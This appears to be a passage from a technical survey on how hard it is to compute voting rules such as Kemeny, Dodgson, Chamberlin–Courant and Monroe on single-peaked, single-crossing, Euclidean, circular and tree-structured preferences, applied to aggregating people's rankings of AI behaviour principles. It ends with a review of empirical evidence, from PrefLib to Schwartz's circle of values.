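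The score is therefore the total number of excess supporters across all rivals. With five voters, *a* wins only if at most two voters prefer any given rival to *a*. Four voters prefer *b* to *a*, three prefer *c* to *a* and three prefer *d* to *a*. The excesses are 2, 1 and 1, so *a* needs four swaps.

The formula fails on single-crossing profiles. In an example from the same work, two voters have the ranking *abpc* and two have *acpb*. Counting excess supporters gives *p* a score of five swaps. But *p* has to gain three votes over *a*, and on each of those ballots it must first pass *b* or *c*, so the real score is six. Dodgson winners are still easy to find on single-crossing profiles. In 2022, Elkind and colleagues listed it as an open problem whether the scores are also easy to compute.

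Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra found a wider gap in difficulty between finding winners and computing scores when voters cast approval ballots. In one version of Young's rule, an alternative needs only to tie with its strongest rivals. The winner is then the most approved alternative, but computing another alternative's score is NP-hard. If the rule requires an outright win against every rival, even finding the winner is Θ₂ᵖ-complete, so a small change in a rule's definition can determine whether it is practical.

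### Strategic voting

A voting rule is strategy-proof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more possible winners, no rule except a dictatorship is strategy-proof if voters can rank the options in any order. But choosing the median peak is strategy-proof when all voters' preferences are single-peaked on a fixed axis.

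Voter 1 wants *a* but gets *c*. Reporting *b* instead of *a* leaves the median at *c*. Voter 1 can move the median only by reporting a favourite to the right of *c*, and that moves the result to *d*, which voter 1 likes even less.

This guarantee assumes that every ballot fits the axis. If people can submit any ranking, someone can gain by creating a cycle. Suppose voter 2, whose real ranking is *bacde*, submits *badce*. Then *d* beats *c*, *c* beats *b* and *b* beats *d*, each by three votes to two. Under Kemeny's rule, *b*, *c* and *d* tie for first place, and a tie-break in favour of *b* would give voter 2 their favourite. A developer could prevent this by asking only for each person's favourite point on the axis, but could then no longer test whether people's rankings fit an axis.

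Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median belongs to a family of strategy-proof rules. The developer adds *n* − 1 fixed votes, called phantom voters, and takes the median of all 2*n* − 1 peaks. On a fixed axis, the rules in this family are the only strategy-proof ones that treat voters equally and never pick an alternative if there is another that everyone prefers.

A developer can use the phantoms to build in a bias openly. For five people there are four phantoms, which cancel out if two are at each end of the axis. If one is at *a* and three are at *e*, the result in the example is *d*. With this placement, the result can be less cautious than a given principle only if at least four of the five people favour something less cautious than that principle.

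The same idea works for numerical weights, if people prefer collective weights closer to their own. The five privacy weights in the earlier example were 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, with a median of 0.2 and a mean of 0.32. Adding phantoms at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 gives a median of 0.3. This is close to the mean, but the person at 0.9 can't raise it by exaggerating.

Some researchers have hoped that NP-hardness would protect other rules by making manipulation hard to plan. That protection is weaker when voters' preferences lie on an axis. Under the veto rule, each ballot counts against the alternative it ranks last. If some ballots have more weight than others, planning a joint manipulation is NP-complete in general but easy on an axis, where only the two end alternatives can come last. For the Borda count with equal weights, the problem is NP-complete in general but solvable in polynomial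 time on an axis for one or two manipulators. Its complexity on an axis for larger groups has been open for more than a decade, according to *Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information* (2025).

NP-hardness never ensured that a typical vote was safe from manipulation, so losing this protection matters less than it may seem. If a developer is confident that people's preferences fit the axis, a strategy-proof rule protects the vote much better.

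### Choosing a set along the axis

The majority relation doesn't determine which set of principles serves the most people, so rules such as Chamberlin–Courant need their own algorithms. Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann (2014) showed in *On the Computation of Fully Proportional Representation* that the Chamberlin–Courant rule takes polynomial time on single-peaked profiles, however many points each ballot position is worth.

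Their method is dynamic programming, which means solving small versions of a problem and building larger ones from the stored answers. Let *z*(*t*, *j*) be the highest score of any set of *j* alternatives whose rightmost member is *t*. For sets of more than one, a program computes

*z*(*t*, *j*) = the maximum, over all *p* to the left of *t*, of *z*(*p*, *j* − 1) + gain(*p*, *t*),

where gain(*p*, *t*) adds up, over the voters who prefer *t* to *p*, how many more points they give to *t*.

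The formula compares *t* only with *p*, its nearest neighbour in the set, which is correct because preferences are single-peaked. A voter who prefers *t* to *p* must also prefer *p* to everything further left, since otherwise *p* would rank below options on both sides of it. So *p* was this voter's favourite in the old set, and the voter gains exactly the difference between *t* and *p*. A voter who prefers *p* to *t* gains nothing, because the old set already contains something better than *t*.

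Now suppose a developer wants to choose two of the five principles, with Borda points from 4 for a first place to 0 for a last place. One principle alone scores 8 (*a*), 12 (*b*), 13 (*c*), 11 (*d*) or 6 (*e*). To find the best pair ending in *d*, the program tries each possible partner:

- Starting from *a*, adding *d* gains 1 point from voter 3, 4 from voter 4 and 3 from voter 5, for a total of 8 + 8 = 16.
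- Starting from *b*, adding *d* gains 3 points from voter 4 and 2 from voter 5, for a total of 12 + 5 = 17.
- Starting from *c*, adding *d* gains 1 point from each of the same two voters, for a total of 13 + 2 = 15.

The other rows work the same way.

| Rightmost principle | Score alone | Best score as part of a pair | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 8 | – | – |
| *b* | 12 | 13 | *ab* |
| *c* | 13 | 16 | *ac* or *bc* |
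| *d* | 11 | 17 | *bd* |
| *e* | 6 | 16 | *be* |

The best pair is *b* and *d*, with 17 points. It leaves out *c*, although *c* beats every other principle by majority and has the highest score on its own. A developer therefore can't build a good menu by starting with the top of a collective ranking and adding to it. If users can pick between the two policies, leaving out *c* may be acceptable because everyone gets their first or second choice. But if the model has to follow one policy with everybody, *c* is easier to defend.

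The stored values also give the best scores for lists of one to five principles, which are 13, 17, 18, 19 and 20. Adding a third principle raises the best score by only one point, and six of the ten possible triples tie at 18.

The number of steps grows with *nm*², which is about 5.6 million for 1,000 people and 75 principles. *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules* describes a faster method that finds a shortest path along the axis with a fixed number of jumps. Its running time is nearly proportional to the number of ballot entries. A developer may also want to know whether a particular principle belongs to any winning set. This question is Θ₂ᵖ-complete in general, but Elkind and colleagues report that it can also be answered in polynomial time on single-peaked profiles.

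An egalitarian version of the rule scores a set of principles by how well it serves the worst-off voter. To check whether *k* principles can give everyone one of their top two, a program moves along the axis from left to right. Each voter's top two are adjacent on the axis, and whenever the program reaches the right-hand principle of a pair with neither chosen, it chooses that principle. In the example, the first pair to end is *ab*, so the program picks *b*, which also satisfies voter 3. The next unsatisfied pair is *cd*, so it picks *d*, which satisfies voters 4 and 5. Two principles are therefore enough, the same two as before.

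### Dividing the voters into blocks

For single-crossing profiles, the algorithm divides up the line of voters instead. Skowron, Faliszewski and colleagues (2013), in *The Complexity of Fully Proportional Representation for Single-Crossing Electorates*, observed that each chosen alternative represents an unbroken block of voters. If *x* represented two voters and *y* represented someone between them, the outer two would prefer *x* to *y* and the one between them would prefer *y* to *x*. The preference between *x* and *y* would then switch twice along the line, which cannot happen in a single-crossing profile.

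To choose two principles, a program therefore only has to try each place to cut the line in two and find the best principle for each side.

| Cut after voter | Best for the left block | Best for the right block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* (4) | *c* (11) | 15 |
| 2 | *a* or *b* (7) | *c* or *d* (9) | 16 |
| 3 | *b* (10) | *d* (7) | 17 |
| 4 | *b* or *c* (11) | *e* (4) | 15 |

The best cut comes after voter 3 and gives the same pair, *b* and *d*. For longer lists, the program uses dynamic programming again, adding one block at a time.

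Skowron and colleagues' algorithm takes on the order of *n*²*mk* steps, or about 750 million to choose ten of 75 principles with 1,000 voters. Constantinescu and Elkind (2021), in *Proportional Representation under Single-Crossing Preferences Revisited*, reduced this to *nmk*, or about 750,000, by deciding for one voter at a time whether to stay with the current principle or move to the next. For Borda points, they also found a method whose running time is nearly linear in the size of the ballots.

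Skowron and colleagues consider the blocks desirable in themselves, because people who share a representative then have similar views. In a profile that is only single-peaked, it may be impossible to divide the voters into such blocks. If the program orders the voters by their favourites, the best assignment sometimes has to break up the blocks.

### Leaving the structure to a standard solver

Attempts to compute proportional approval voting with dynamic programming failed. Edith Elkind and Martin Lackner conjectured that the rule would stay NP-hard even when principles lie on an axis and each person approves an unbroken stretch of them. Peters refuted this with an integer program, a list of linear conditions on variables that must be whole numbers.

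In this program, each principle has a variable *y*, which is 1 if the principle is chosen and 0 if not. Each voter has variables *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, which count for 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in the total score. The *y*'s must add up to *k*, and each voter's *x*'s can add up to no more than the number of chosen principles that the voter approves.

Integer programs are hard to solve in general, but allowing fractional variables turns them into linear programs, which are easy. The solution may then be unusable because it selects fractions of principles. Suppose three principles are to be chosen from two groups of three, and six voters each approve a different pair from within one group. Any choice of three principles leaves at least one voter with none they approve. But a linear program can choose half of each of the six principles, which gives every voter the equivalent of one approved principle.

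This problem disappears when preferences lie on an axis. The approvals form a table with a row for each voter, a column for each principle and a 1 for each approval. When the columns follow the order of the axis, the 1s in each row are consecutive. Every square block of rows and columns from such a table has a determinant of −1, 0 or 1, a property called total unimodularity. The corner solutions of a linear program are found by solving equations in which the only division is by such determinants. Dividing whole numbers by 1 or −1 produces no fractions, so an optimal solution in whole numbers always exists, and a solver can find it efficiently.

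The developer doesn't need to know the axis, or even whether there is one, because standard solvers start with the linear version. On a single-peaked profile they finish there, and on any other profile they continue with a slower search that still gives the right answer. Peters gives similar programs for the Chamberlin–Courant rule and for rules that also give voters credit for their second and third favourites in the set. This is probably the most practical method for a team that can run an off-the-shelf solver, because the answer is still correct when a few ballots don't fit the axis, though the program may take longer.

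The method failed for the reverse structure, in which the voters are ordered and each principle's supporters are consecutive. This could happen if voters were ordered by their attitude to risk and each principle appealed to one range of attitudes. In this case, the condition that fixes the number of principles breaks total unimodularity. The problem stayed open for ten years, until Manurangsi and Sornat (2026) solved it in *Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Thiele Voting Rules with Voter Interval Preferences*.

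Their algorithm drops that condition and instead subtracts a penalty from the score for each chosen principle. The remaining program is totally unimodular. Higher penalties lead to smaller sets, so the algorithm searches for the penalty that produces *k* principles. In the five-voter example, the best Chamberlin–Courant scores for one to five principles were 13, 17, 18, 19 and 20. Any penalty between 1 and 4 points makes two principles the best choice. But no penalty singles out three, because at exactly 1 every size from two to five is equally good.

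In such a case, the algorithm combines a set that is too small with one that is too large to get a set of the right size. This works because the best score has diminishing returns as the set grows, which is a new theorem. The proof works by pooling the principles from both sets and dividing them again so that each voter's approved principles are split as evenly as possible. An even split never lowers the total score, since each extra approved principle is worth no more to a voter than the one before.

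Google's Gemini contributed the main ideas. It first proposed an incorrect algorithm, then suggested using a price but could not prove that it worked. When Manurangsi and Sornat stated the missing theorem on its own, Gemini's Deep Think version proved it in its first response, in a slightly simpler form than the published one.

### Where one dimension is not enough

Monroe's rule is the main exception. It requires the chosen principles to represent groups as equal in size as possible, so some voters may get a representative that isn't their favourite in the set. This causes no difficulty in the five-voter example, because *b* represents three people and *d* two. But adding a principle can force voters anywhere along the line to change representatives, and the algorithms above rely on such changes staying local.

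Skowron and colleagues proved that Monroe's rule with Borda points remains NP-hard on single-crossing profiles, and showed that requiring unbroken blocks of voters can rule out every optimal solution. Betzler and colleagues found that on single-peaked profiles the rule can be computed in polynomial time for approval ballots but is NP-hard for at least one way of assigning points. The Borda case on single-peaked profiles was open in 2022, and no later paper appears to have settled it.

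The egalitarian version of Monroe's rule is easier to compute. It takes polynomial time on single-peaked profiles, and on single-crossing profiles if every alternative is some voter's first choice. A developer who mainly wants each group to have its fair share of a constitution can also avoid the difficulty by collecting approval ballots and using proportional approval voting.

| Rule | Single-peaked | Single-crossing |
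|---|---|---|
| Kemeny and Slater | polynomial | polynomial |
| Young, winners and scores | polynomial | polynomial |
| Dodgson, winners | polynomial | polynomial |
| Dodgson, scores | polynomial | open in 2022 |
| Chamberlin–Courant, standard and egalitarian | polynomial | polynomial |
| Proportional approval voting | polynomial if each voter approves a stretch of the axis | polynomial if each principle's supporters form a stretch of the voter order |
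| Monroe with Borda points | open in 2022 | NP-hard |
| Monroe, egalitarian | polynomial | polynomial if every alternative is someone's favourite, otherwise open in 2022 |

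## What stays hard in two dimensions, on circles and on trees

A single axis can't describe people who care about two things. Two dimensions, a circle and a branching tree all allow a wider range of opinions, but Kemeny's rule is NP-hard on each of them. Other rules stay easy to compute on some of these domains, but it's hard to guess which rules from how restrictive a domain looks.

### A majority cycle in the plane

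Suppose policies for risky requests differ in how cautious they are and how much the model explains itself. Each policy is a point (caution, explanation). Under policy *a*, at (0, 0), the model helps without comment. Under *b*, at (4, 0), it refuses without comment. Under *c*, at (2, 4), it helps in part and explains at length. Three people each have an ideal point and prefer policies closer to it.

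| Person | Ideal point | Squared distance to *a*, *b*, *c* | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 9, 17 | *abc* |
| 2 | (4, 2) | 20, 4, 8 | *bca* |
| 3 | (1, 3) | 10, 18, 2 | *cab* |

This is Condorcet's cycle. Nobody here holds an odd view, and all three agree on what the two dimensions are.

The plane allows cycles because it allows many more rankings than a line does. For each pair of policies, the line halfway between them separates the people who prefer one from those who prefer the other. Five policies have ten such lines, which cut the plane into at most 46 regions, each with its own ranking, while a single axis allows 16 rankings. *Euclidean preferences in the plane under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms* (Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová, 2022) shows that the maximum grows in proportion to the fourth power of the number of alternatives, even if distance is the sum of the differences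 along the two dimensions. With that kind of distance, at most four alternatives can come last. A developer could therefore rule out placing people and principles in the plane this way if five different principles each came last on at least one ballot.

A looser version of two-dimensional structure excludes even less. It requires only that nobody rank an alternative below two others if it lies between them on both axes. Elkind and colleagues prove that every profile with up to four alternatives meets this condition. With three axes, every profile with up to 16 alternatives does.

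### Why Kemeny's rule stays hard in the plane

Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová also proved that computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard for Euclidean preferences in two or more dimensions. According to Elkind and colleagues, the proof assumes that the algorithm is given everyone's position, so the ranking is hard to compute even with that information. Peters showed that finding such positions is itself NP-hard.

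Some voting problems stay hard in two dimensions because points in the plane can produce any pattern of majority margins, as long as the margins are all even or all odd. McGarvey's method for unrestricted rankings built such patterns from pairs of voters who cancel out on every pair of alternatives except one, and a version of it works in the plane. If the alternatives lie on a circle, a voter ranks them by how close their direction from the centre is to the voter's own, so two voters in exactly opposite directions have opposite rankings.

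With *a* at 0°, *b* at 100° and *c* at 220°, the line halfway between *a* and *b* runs through 50° and 230°. A voter at 49° has the ranking *abc*, and a voter at 231° has the ranking *cab*. The voters are almost opposite each other, so their preferences cancel out on the pairs that involve *c*, but both are just on *a*'s side of the line. Together they give *a* a margin of 2 over *b* and leave the other margins unchanged. Adding two voters in this way works for any number of alternatives if no two pairs share a halfway line. Repeating it can reproduce every network that makes the feedback arc set problem hard. Slater's rule depends only on the majority relation, so it stays hard too.

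Kemeny's rule is hard in three dimensions even with only three voters, because any three rankings can be represented there. Each voter has their own axis, with the alternatives placed along it in the order of their ballot, and the voter is located far out beyond their favourite. Peters's proof that the rule is hard for three unrestricted rankings therefore also covers this case.

### Searching only the rankings that fit the placement

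On a line, with an odd number of voters, the Kemeny ranking always fits the same axis as the ballots. In the plane, it may be a ranking that no voter's position could produce. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) gives this as one reason why finding the Kemeny ranking can be NP-hard in the plane.

Hamm, Lackner and Rapberger's *Computing Kemeny Rankings From d-Euclidean Preferences* changes the problem to allow only rankings that fit the placement. Each of these rankings belongs to a region between the halfway lines. The algorithm maps the regions, with each line crossing adding a distance of one for every pair of alternatives that switches order, and then finds the region with the smallest total distance to the voters. This takes polynomial time for any fixed number of dimensions. With 75 principles, there are at most about 3.8 million regions in the plane, which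 a computer can search, but there can be about 3.4 billion in three dimensions.

The answer can differ from the true Kemeny ranking. In an example from the same work, three voters have the rankings *bcad*, *dcba* and *adbc*. The only Kemeny ranking is *dbca*, with seven disagreements, but no point in the given placement produces it. The best rankings that a point does produce are the three voters' own, with eight disagreements each.

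The loss is never more than a factor of two. The ballot closest to the Kemeny ranking fits the placement, and its distance from any other ballot is at most its own distance from the Kemeny ranking plus the other ballot's. Since no ballot is closer to the Kemeny ranking, the total over all voters is at most twice the minimum. The largest ratio Hamm and colleagues knew of was the 8/7 in the example. They also generated 7,800 random elections in the plane, with 3 to 15 voters and 4 to 7 alternatives, and the restricted answer was worse than the optimum in only 84 of them. These elections were small, so the result is weak evidence about lists of 75 principles.

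The restriction is attractive for a value specification because the result is the ranking of a possible person with an ideal point. A developer could publish that point, say moderate caution and a fair amount of explanation. The same point would also rank a new policy that nobody had voted on, once someone had placed the policy in the plane. However, the outcome then depends on the placement as well as the ballots. If the dimensions are wrong or incomplete, the method can reject the ranking closest to the ballots because that ranking doesn't fit the dimensions. The linear version of Kemeny's rule that Ge and colleagues studied has a similar restriction and can override a unanimous preference, so a developer should check whether the result does this.

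The same search can produce several specifications for different groups. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* considers how to choose *k* rankings that fit a placement and minimize the total distance from each voter to the nearest chosen ranking. This takes polynomial time when *k* and the number of dimensions are fixed, but for single-peaked preferences the problem is already intractable with two rankings. A placement in the plane allows only about *m*⁴ rankings, while an axis allows 2^(*m*−1), so for long lists there are far fewer rankings to try in the plane. If *k* can grow, the problem is NP-complete in the plane too.

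### Circles and horseshoes

In the earlier example with five principles, a sixth voter with the ranking *aebcd* put both extremes, *a* and *e*, above the compromises, so the ballots no longer all fit the axis. If the axis is bent into a circle, *a* and *e* become neighbours, and this voter's top two, three and four principles each form an unbroken arc. The other five ballots still fit, so the whole profile is single-peaked on a circle. A circle of five alternatives allows 40 of the 120 possible rankings.

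Almost everything that made Kemeny's rule easy on a line disappears on a circle. Preferences on a circle can produce Condorcet's cycle and every other pattern of majorities, which makes Kemeny's rule NP-hard. Elkind and colleagues report that the protection against strategic voting is also lost, since only a dictatorship is strategy-proof on a circle unless some alternative can never win.

Young's rule and several committee rules remain easy on a circle. The method for solving the integer program for proportional approval voting on an axis relied on each voter approving an unbroken stretch of principles. When the circle is cut open to make a line, a voter whose approved arc crosses the cut has one piece at each end, but the principles this voter doesn't approve form an unbroken stretch. The number of chosen principles the voter approves is *k* minus the number chosen from that stretch. Rewriting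 the condition this way restores total unimodularity, so a linear program again finds a solution in whole numbers. The same change works for the Chamberlin–Courant rule, because each voter's top choices always form an arc.

Ordering the voters instead leads to two-crossing profiles, in which the preference between any two alternatives switches at most twice along the line. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Voting in Two-Crossing Elections*, motivate these profiles with the horseshoe theory of politics, on which the far left and far right are closer to each other than to the centre. The six-voter example is two-crossing because the preference between each pair of principles switches once between voters 1 and 5, and placing the sixth voter after them adds at most one more switch. A developer can test for this structure in a number of steps that grows with *nm*².

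Constantinescu and Wattenhofer prove that Kemeny's and Slater's rules are NP-hard on two-crossing profiles. This can be seen from the voters placed around a circle in the plane. Going once around the circle crosses the line halfway between any two candidates twice, at opposite points, so the voters' preference between those candidates switches at most twice. These profiles are also single-peaked on a circle, so the same construction shows that Kemeny's rule is hard for two-dimensional Euclidean profiles, two-crossing profiles and profiles that are single-peaked on a circle.

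Young scores and Chamberlin–Courant committees, however, can be computed in polynomial time on two-crossing profiles. On a single-crossing profile, each chosen principle represents one unbroken block of voters. With two switches, a principle can represent voters on both sides of another principle's block, but two principles can't alternate *x*, *y*, *x*, *y*. The blocks nest inside one another, so dynamic programming over stretches of voters works. Three switches allow that alternation, and Chamberlin–Courant is then NP-hard. Kemeny's rule becomes hard earlier, when the limit rises from one switch to two.

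### Other rules in the plane

In 2022, Elkind and colleagues listed the difficulty of Dodgson's rule, Young's rule and committee rules in the plane as an open problem, although part of the answer for committees was already known. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) reports that proportional approval voting and the approval version of Chamberlin–Courant are NP-hard even for two-dimensional Euclidean approval ballots. *Multiwinner Elections under Minimax Chamberlin-Courant Rule in Euclidean Space* (2022) proves that the egalitarian version of Chamberlin–Courant with rankings is NP-hard in two or more dimensions. It also gives fast approximation algorithms, some with guarantees close to the best possible. It leaves open the difficulty of the standard version, which sums all voters' scores.

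No later paper appears to have settled whether Dodgson's or Young's rule is hard in the plane. The proof for Kemeny's rule doesn't carry over, because Dodgson and Young scores depend on individual ballots as well as on the margins. A hardness proof for Young's rule also can't use voters around a circle, because their profiles are two-crossing and the rule is easy on such profiles. The same is true of the standard Chamberlin–Courant rule. According to *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences* (2025), nobody had yet shown that a profile with two or more dimensions gives a direct algorithmic advantage, despite significant efforts.

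Researchers have still computed such committees. In *What Do Multiwinner Voting Rules Do?*, Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2017) generated 40,000 random elections in the plane, each with 200 voters and 200 candidates. They used integer programs to find committees of 20 under the Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe rules. Those elections are larger than a vote on 75 principles, except in the number of voters.

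### Trees

Alternatives can also be arranged on a tree so that each voter's top choices, however many are counted, form a connected part. A tree could suit a list of principles if people agree about the moderate options but see several kinds of extreme, each on its own branch.

With an odd number of voters, a tree guarantees a Condorcet winner. On each link, one alternative beats the other in a pairwise vote, and because a tree has no loops, some alternative must beat all its neighbours. The path from this alternative to any more distant rival passes through one of those neighbours. Everyone who prefers the alternative to that neighbour also prefers it to the rival, so it beats the rival too. The Kemeny, Young and Dodgson rules all elect this winner, so a developer who needs only one default policy has an easy problem.

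Finding a full order of priority with Kemeny's rule, however, stays NP-hard on trees. Suppose a developer adds a principle that everyone ranks first, such as never helping anyone plan a killing. The new profile is single-peaked on a star, a tree in which one central alternative is linked to all the others. The new principle is the centre and comes first on every ballot, so each voter's top alternatives are connected, whatever order the rest are in. Every Kemeny ranking of the longer list is the new principle followed by a Kemeny ranking of the old list. An efficient algorithm for stars would therefore also solve the problem for unrestricted rankings, which is NP-hard.

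The trick also shows that a good fit to a tree may mean little, since a single uncontroversial item is enough for any set of ballots to pass the test. If that item is removed, the structure can disappear. As of 2022, it was still an open problem whether Kemeny rankings are easy to compute on trees that are more like a line, such as those with few tips.

The Chamberlin–Courant rule with Borda points is NP-hard on trees in general but easy on a star. Every ballot that fits a star ranks the centre first or second, so a committee that includes the centre serves every voter well, and the remaining seats go to the most common first choices. Elkind and colleagues also report polynomial-time algorithms for trees with few tips, for trees with few alternatives that are not tips, and for the egalitarian version of the rule on every tree.

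The Kemeny and Chamberlin–Courant rules both become easy to compute when the voters, rather than the alternatives, are placed on a tree. In a profile that is single-crossing on a tree, the voters who prefer *x* to *y* form a connected part of the tree, for every *x* and *y*. Any two majorities share a voter, and when every two of a tree's connected parts overlap, all of those parts share a point. With an odd number of voters, some voter is therefore in the majority on every pair, and that voter's ballot is the Kemeny ranking. Constantinescu and Elkind found that an earlier Chamberlin–Courant algorithm for this domain could take exponential time, and replaced it with one that needs on the order of *nmk* steps. For voters on a grid, their exact algorithm depends on an unproved conjecture.

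### Group-separable preferences

Some people may rank values by first sorting them into groups. For example, one person puts honesty and accuracy above privacy and consent, another does the reverse, and each then orders the values within the groups. A profile is group-separable if every subset of two or more alternatives can be split into two parts so that each voter ranks everything in one part above everything in the other.

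Kemeny's rule is easy to compute when rankings are group-separable. With an odd number of voters, a majority vote at each split on which part comes first produces the majority ranking. But the Chamberlin–Courant rule is NP-hard. If the principles are taken one at a time, in the same order for every voter, and each voter places the current one either above or below all that remain, the resulting rankings are group-separable. Any two principles can still take the top two places on a ballot, which is enough for the vertex cover proof because each of its voters approves just two principles. Young scores are also NP-hard to compute for group-separable rankings, although finding a Young winner is easy.

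A developer with group-separable ballots could thus compute an order of priority easily but would face an NP-hard problem when choosing a menu of responses, while two-crossing ballots would make the menu easy and the order hard. The number of rankings that a domain allows doesn't predict hardness either. With five alternatives, group-separable profiles contain at most 16 different rankings, the same number as an axis allows, and a circle allows 40, but of these three domains only the group-separable one makes Chamberlin–Courant hard. A developer who knows only that ballots are structured therefore can't tell whether the computation will be easy, because that also depends on the rule.

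| Domain | Kemeny ranking | Young's rule | Chamberlin–Courant, standard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked on a circle | NP-hard | polynomial | polynomial |
| Two-crossing | NP-hard | polynomial | polynomial |
| Euclidean, two or more dimensions | NP-hard | apparently open | NP-hard for approval ballots, open for rankings in 2022 |
| Single-peaked on a tree | NP-hard | winners polynomial | NP-hard |
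| Single-crossing on a tree, odd *n* | polynomial | winners polynomial | polynomial |
| Group-separable, odd *n* | polynomial | winners polynomial, scores NP-hard | NP-hard |

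## Evidence on the structure of people's value rankings

If people's value rankings fit a shared axis, most of the hard voting rules would be easy to compute, while fitting a plane or a circle would help with only some of them. Researchers have tested thousands of ranking data sets for these structures, but few of the data sets concern values. Psychologists who study values mostly collect ratings instead of rankings, and they look for looser kinds of structure.

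### Rankings of candidates, songs and sports teams

PrefLib is a public library of real preference data, from political elections to tastes in sushi. *On Recognising Nearly Single-Crossing Preferences* (Jaeckle, Peters and Elkind, 2018) reported that none of PrefLib's profiles was single-peaked or single-crossing.

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2023) added 7,582 profiles from sports results, music charts and indicators such as the quality of life in cities. A "voter" in these data may be one week's tennis ranking or one day's chart. Boehmer and Schaar drew 500 samples of 30 rankings over 15 alternatives from each of 12 data sets. Only 1.3 per cent of the samples were single-peaked and 2.3 per cent were single-crossing. Nearly all of these came from weekly rankings of professional fighters, which hardly change between weeks.

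Most of the other samples were far from having either structure. In a typical sample, Boehmer and Schaar had to delete about 23 of the 30 voters to obtain a shared axis, or about 20 to obtain a single-crossing order. Deleting alternatives worked little better, since deleting up to four produced either structure in only about 15 per cent of samples.

Data from human voters look similar. Boehmer and Schaar cite a study that found no evidence of restricted domains in five-candidate presidential elections at the American Psychological Association. They also cite a study of Netflix users' rankings of three or four films, in which 0.03 per cent of profiles were single-peaked. *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations* (Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier, 2013) examines two sets of ballots from the 2002 Irish general election, each with nine candidates and over 10,000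 voters. Making the ballots single-peaked on one axis would require removing more than 95 per cent of the voters. The ballots were nearly single-peaked in two dimensions, but that condition excludes far fewer rankings than a single axis does.

A stricter requirement is that voters and alternatives can be placed in a plane so that each voter prefers closer alternatives to more distant ones. *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences* reports that at least 91.5 per cent of PrefLib's profiles fail it. The paper's programs gave a definite answer for all but 60 of more than 7,700 profiles, nearly always in under a second, although the problem is intractable in the worst case. Many profiles fail because they contain three voters and an alternative *o* such that, for each of the seven possible groups of these voters (each one alone, each pair, and all three), there is another alternative that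 only the voters in that group prefer to *o*.

In a plane, the line halfway between *o* and a rival separates the rival's supporters from *o* and the other voters. Lines would therefore have to split four points, *o* and the three voters, in every possible way. No four points allow this. Either one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, and no line separates it from them, or the points are the corners of a quadrilateral, and no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The pattern needs eight alternatives, and any three rankings of seven or fewer alternatives fit in a plane.

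Failing these tests does not mean that majorities form cycles. Boehmer and Schaar found a Condorcet winner in most of their samples.

### Where real profiles lie on a map

Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing a Map of Elections*, describe a way to compare whole profiles by drawing each one as a point, with similar profiles close together. Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2025), in *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes*, drew such a map for a large part of PrefLib. Most profiles fell among three kinds of randomly generated ones:

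- Euclidean profiles in 2 to 10 dimensions
- Mallows profiles, whose ballots scatter around one central ranking
- urn profiles, in which many voters repeat an earlier ballot

This is weak evidence that real preferences are Euclidean, because the map compares profiles by only three numbers. Agreement is the average majority margin as a share of the voters. Polarisation measures how much better two ballots represent everyone than one ballot does. Diversity measures how far voters are, on average, from the best one to five representative ballots. Two small profiles from earlier sections illustrate how little we can infer about structure from these numbers.

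| Profile | Diversity | Agreement | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five principles, five voters, single-peaked | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Condorcet's cycle, three voters | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The profile with a perfect axis and the profile with a majority cycle are 0.05 apart, while a unanimous profile and one split into two exactly opposed camps are about 1.4 apart. The first two would therefore be almost indistinguishable by distance. Ten dimensions also impose no restriction when there are 11 or fewer alternatives.

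The map shows that PrefLib contains almost no strongly polarised profiles, which Szufa and colleagues also found. Opinions on contested AI behaviour may be more divided than opinions on films or figure skaters. That division could make them more structured, because two camps with exactly opposite rankings always fit on the same axis. PrefLib is therefore uncertain evidence about how people rank values.

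### Schwartz's circle of values

The best-known model of human values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who in 1992 arranged ten basic values in a circle. In order, they are power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security, which is next to power. Neighbouring values serve similar motives, and opposite values conflict. For example, pursuing personal success (achievement) conflicts with caring for the welfare of people close to oneself (benevolence).

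*Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2018) notes that the model has support from 80 countries. In the usual study, people rate how important each value is as a guiding principle in their lives. Researchers correlate the ratings across people and use multidimensional scaling to draw a map that places strongly correlated values close together. The values tend to fall in roughly the circle the model predicts.

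If people also ranked the values in line with this circle, each person's top values would form an unbroken arc, and the profile would be single-peaked on a circle. The correlations don't imply that people rank this way, because they leave out how popular each value is. *Taking Advantage of the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Huismans and van Schuur, 2010) reports ratings from 267 first-year students. The highest averages were 5.0 for self-direction, 4.9 for benevolence and 4.8 for hedonism. Universalism, which lies between self-direction and benevolence on the circle, averaged only 3.9. A ranking by these averages doesn't follow the circle, because its top two values are not neighbours. A circle of correlations describes how people differ from the average person, and it can be accurate even if most people's rankings don't follow it.

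Huismans and van Schuur came closer to testing individuals. They gave each student a 1 for every value the student rated at or above the sample average and a 0 for every other value. A computer program then searched for the circular order that left the fewest students with contradictory patterns, and it found Schwartz's order. They were able to place 246 students (92 per cent) on the circle, based on each student's longest run of 0s or, if several runs tied, the longest run of 1s.

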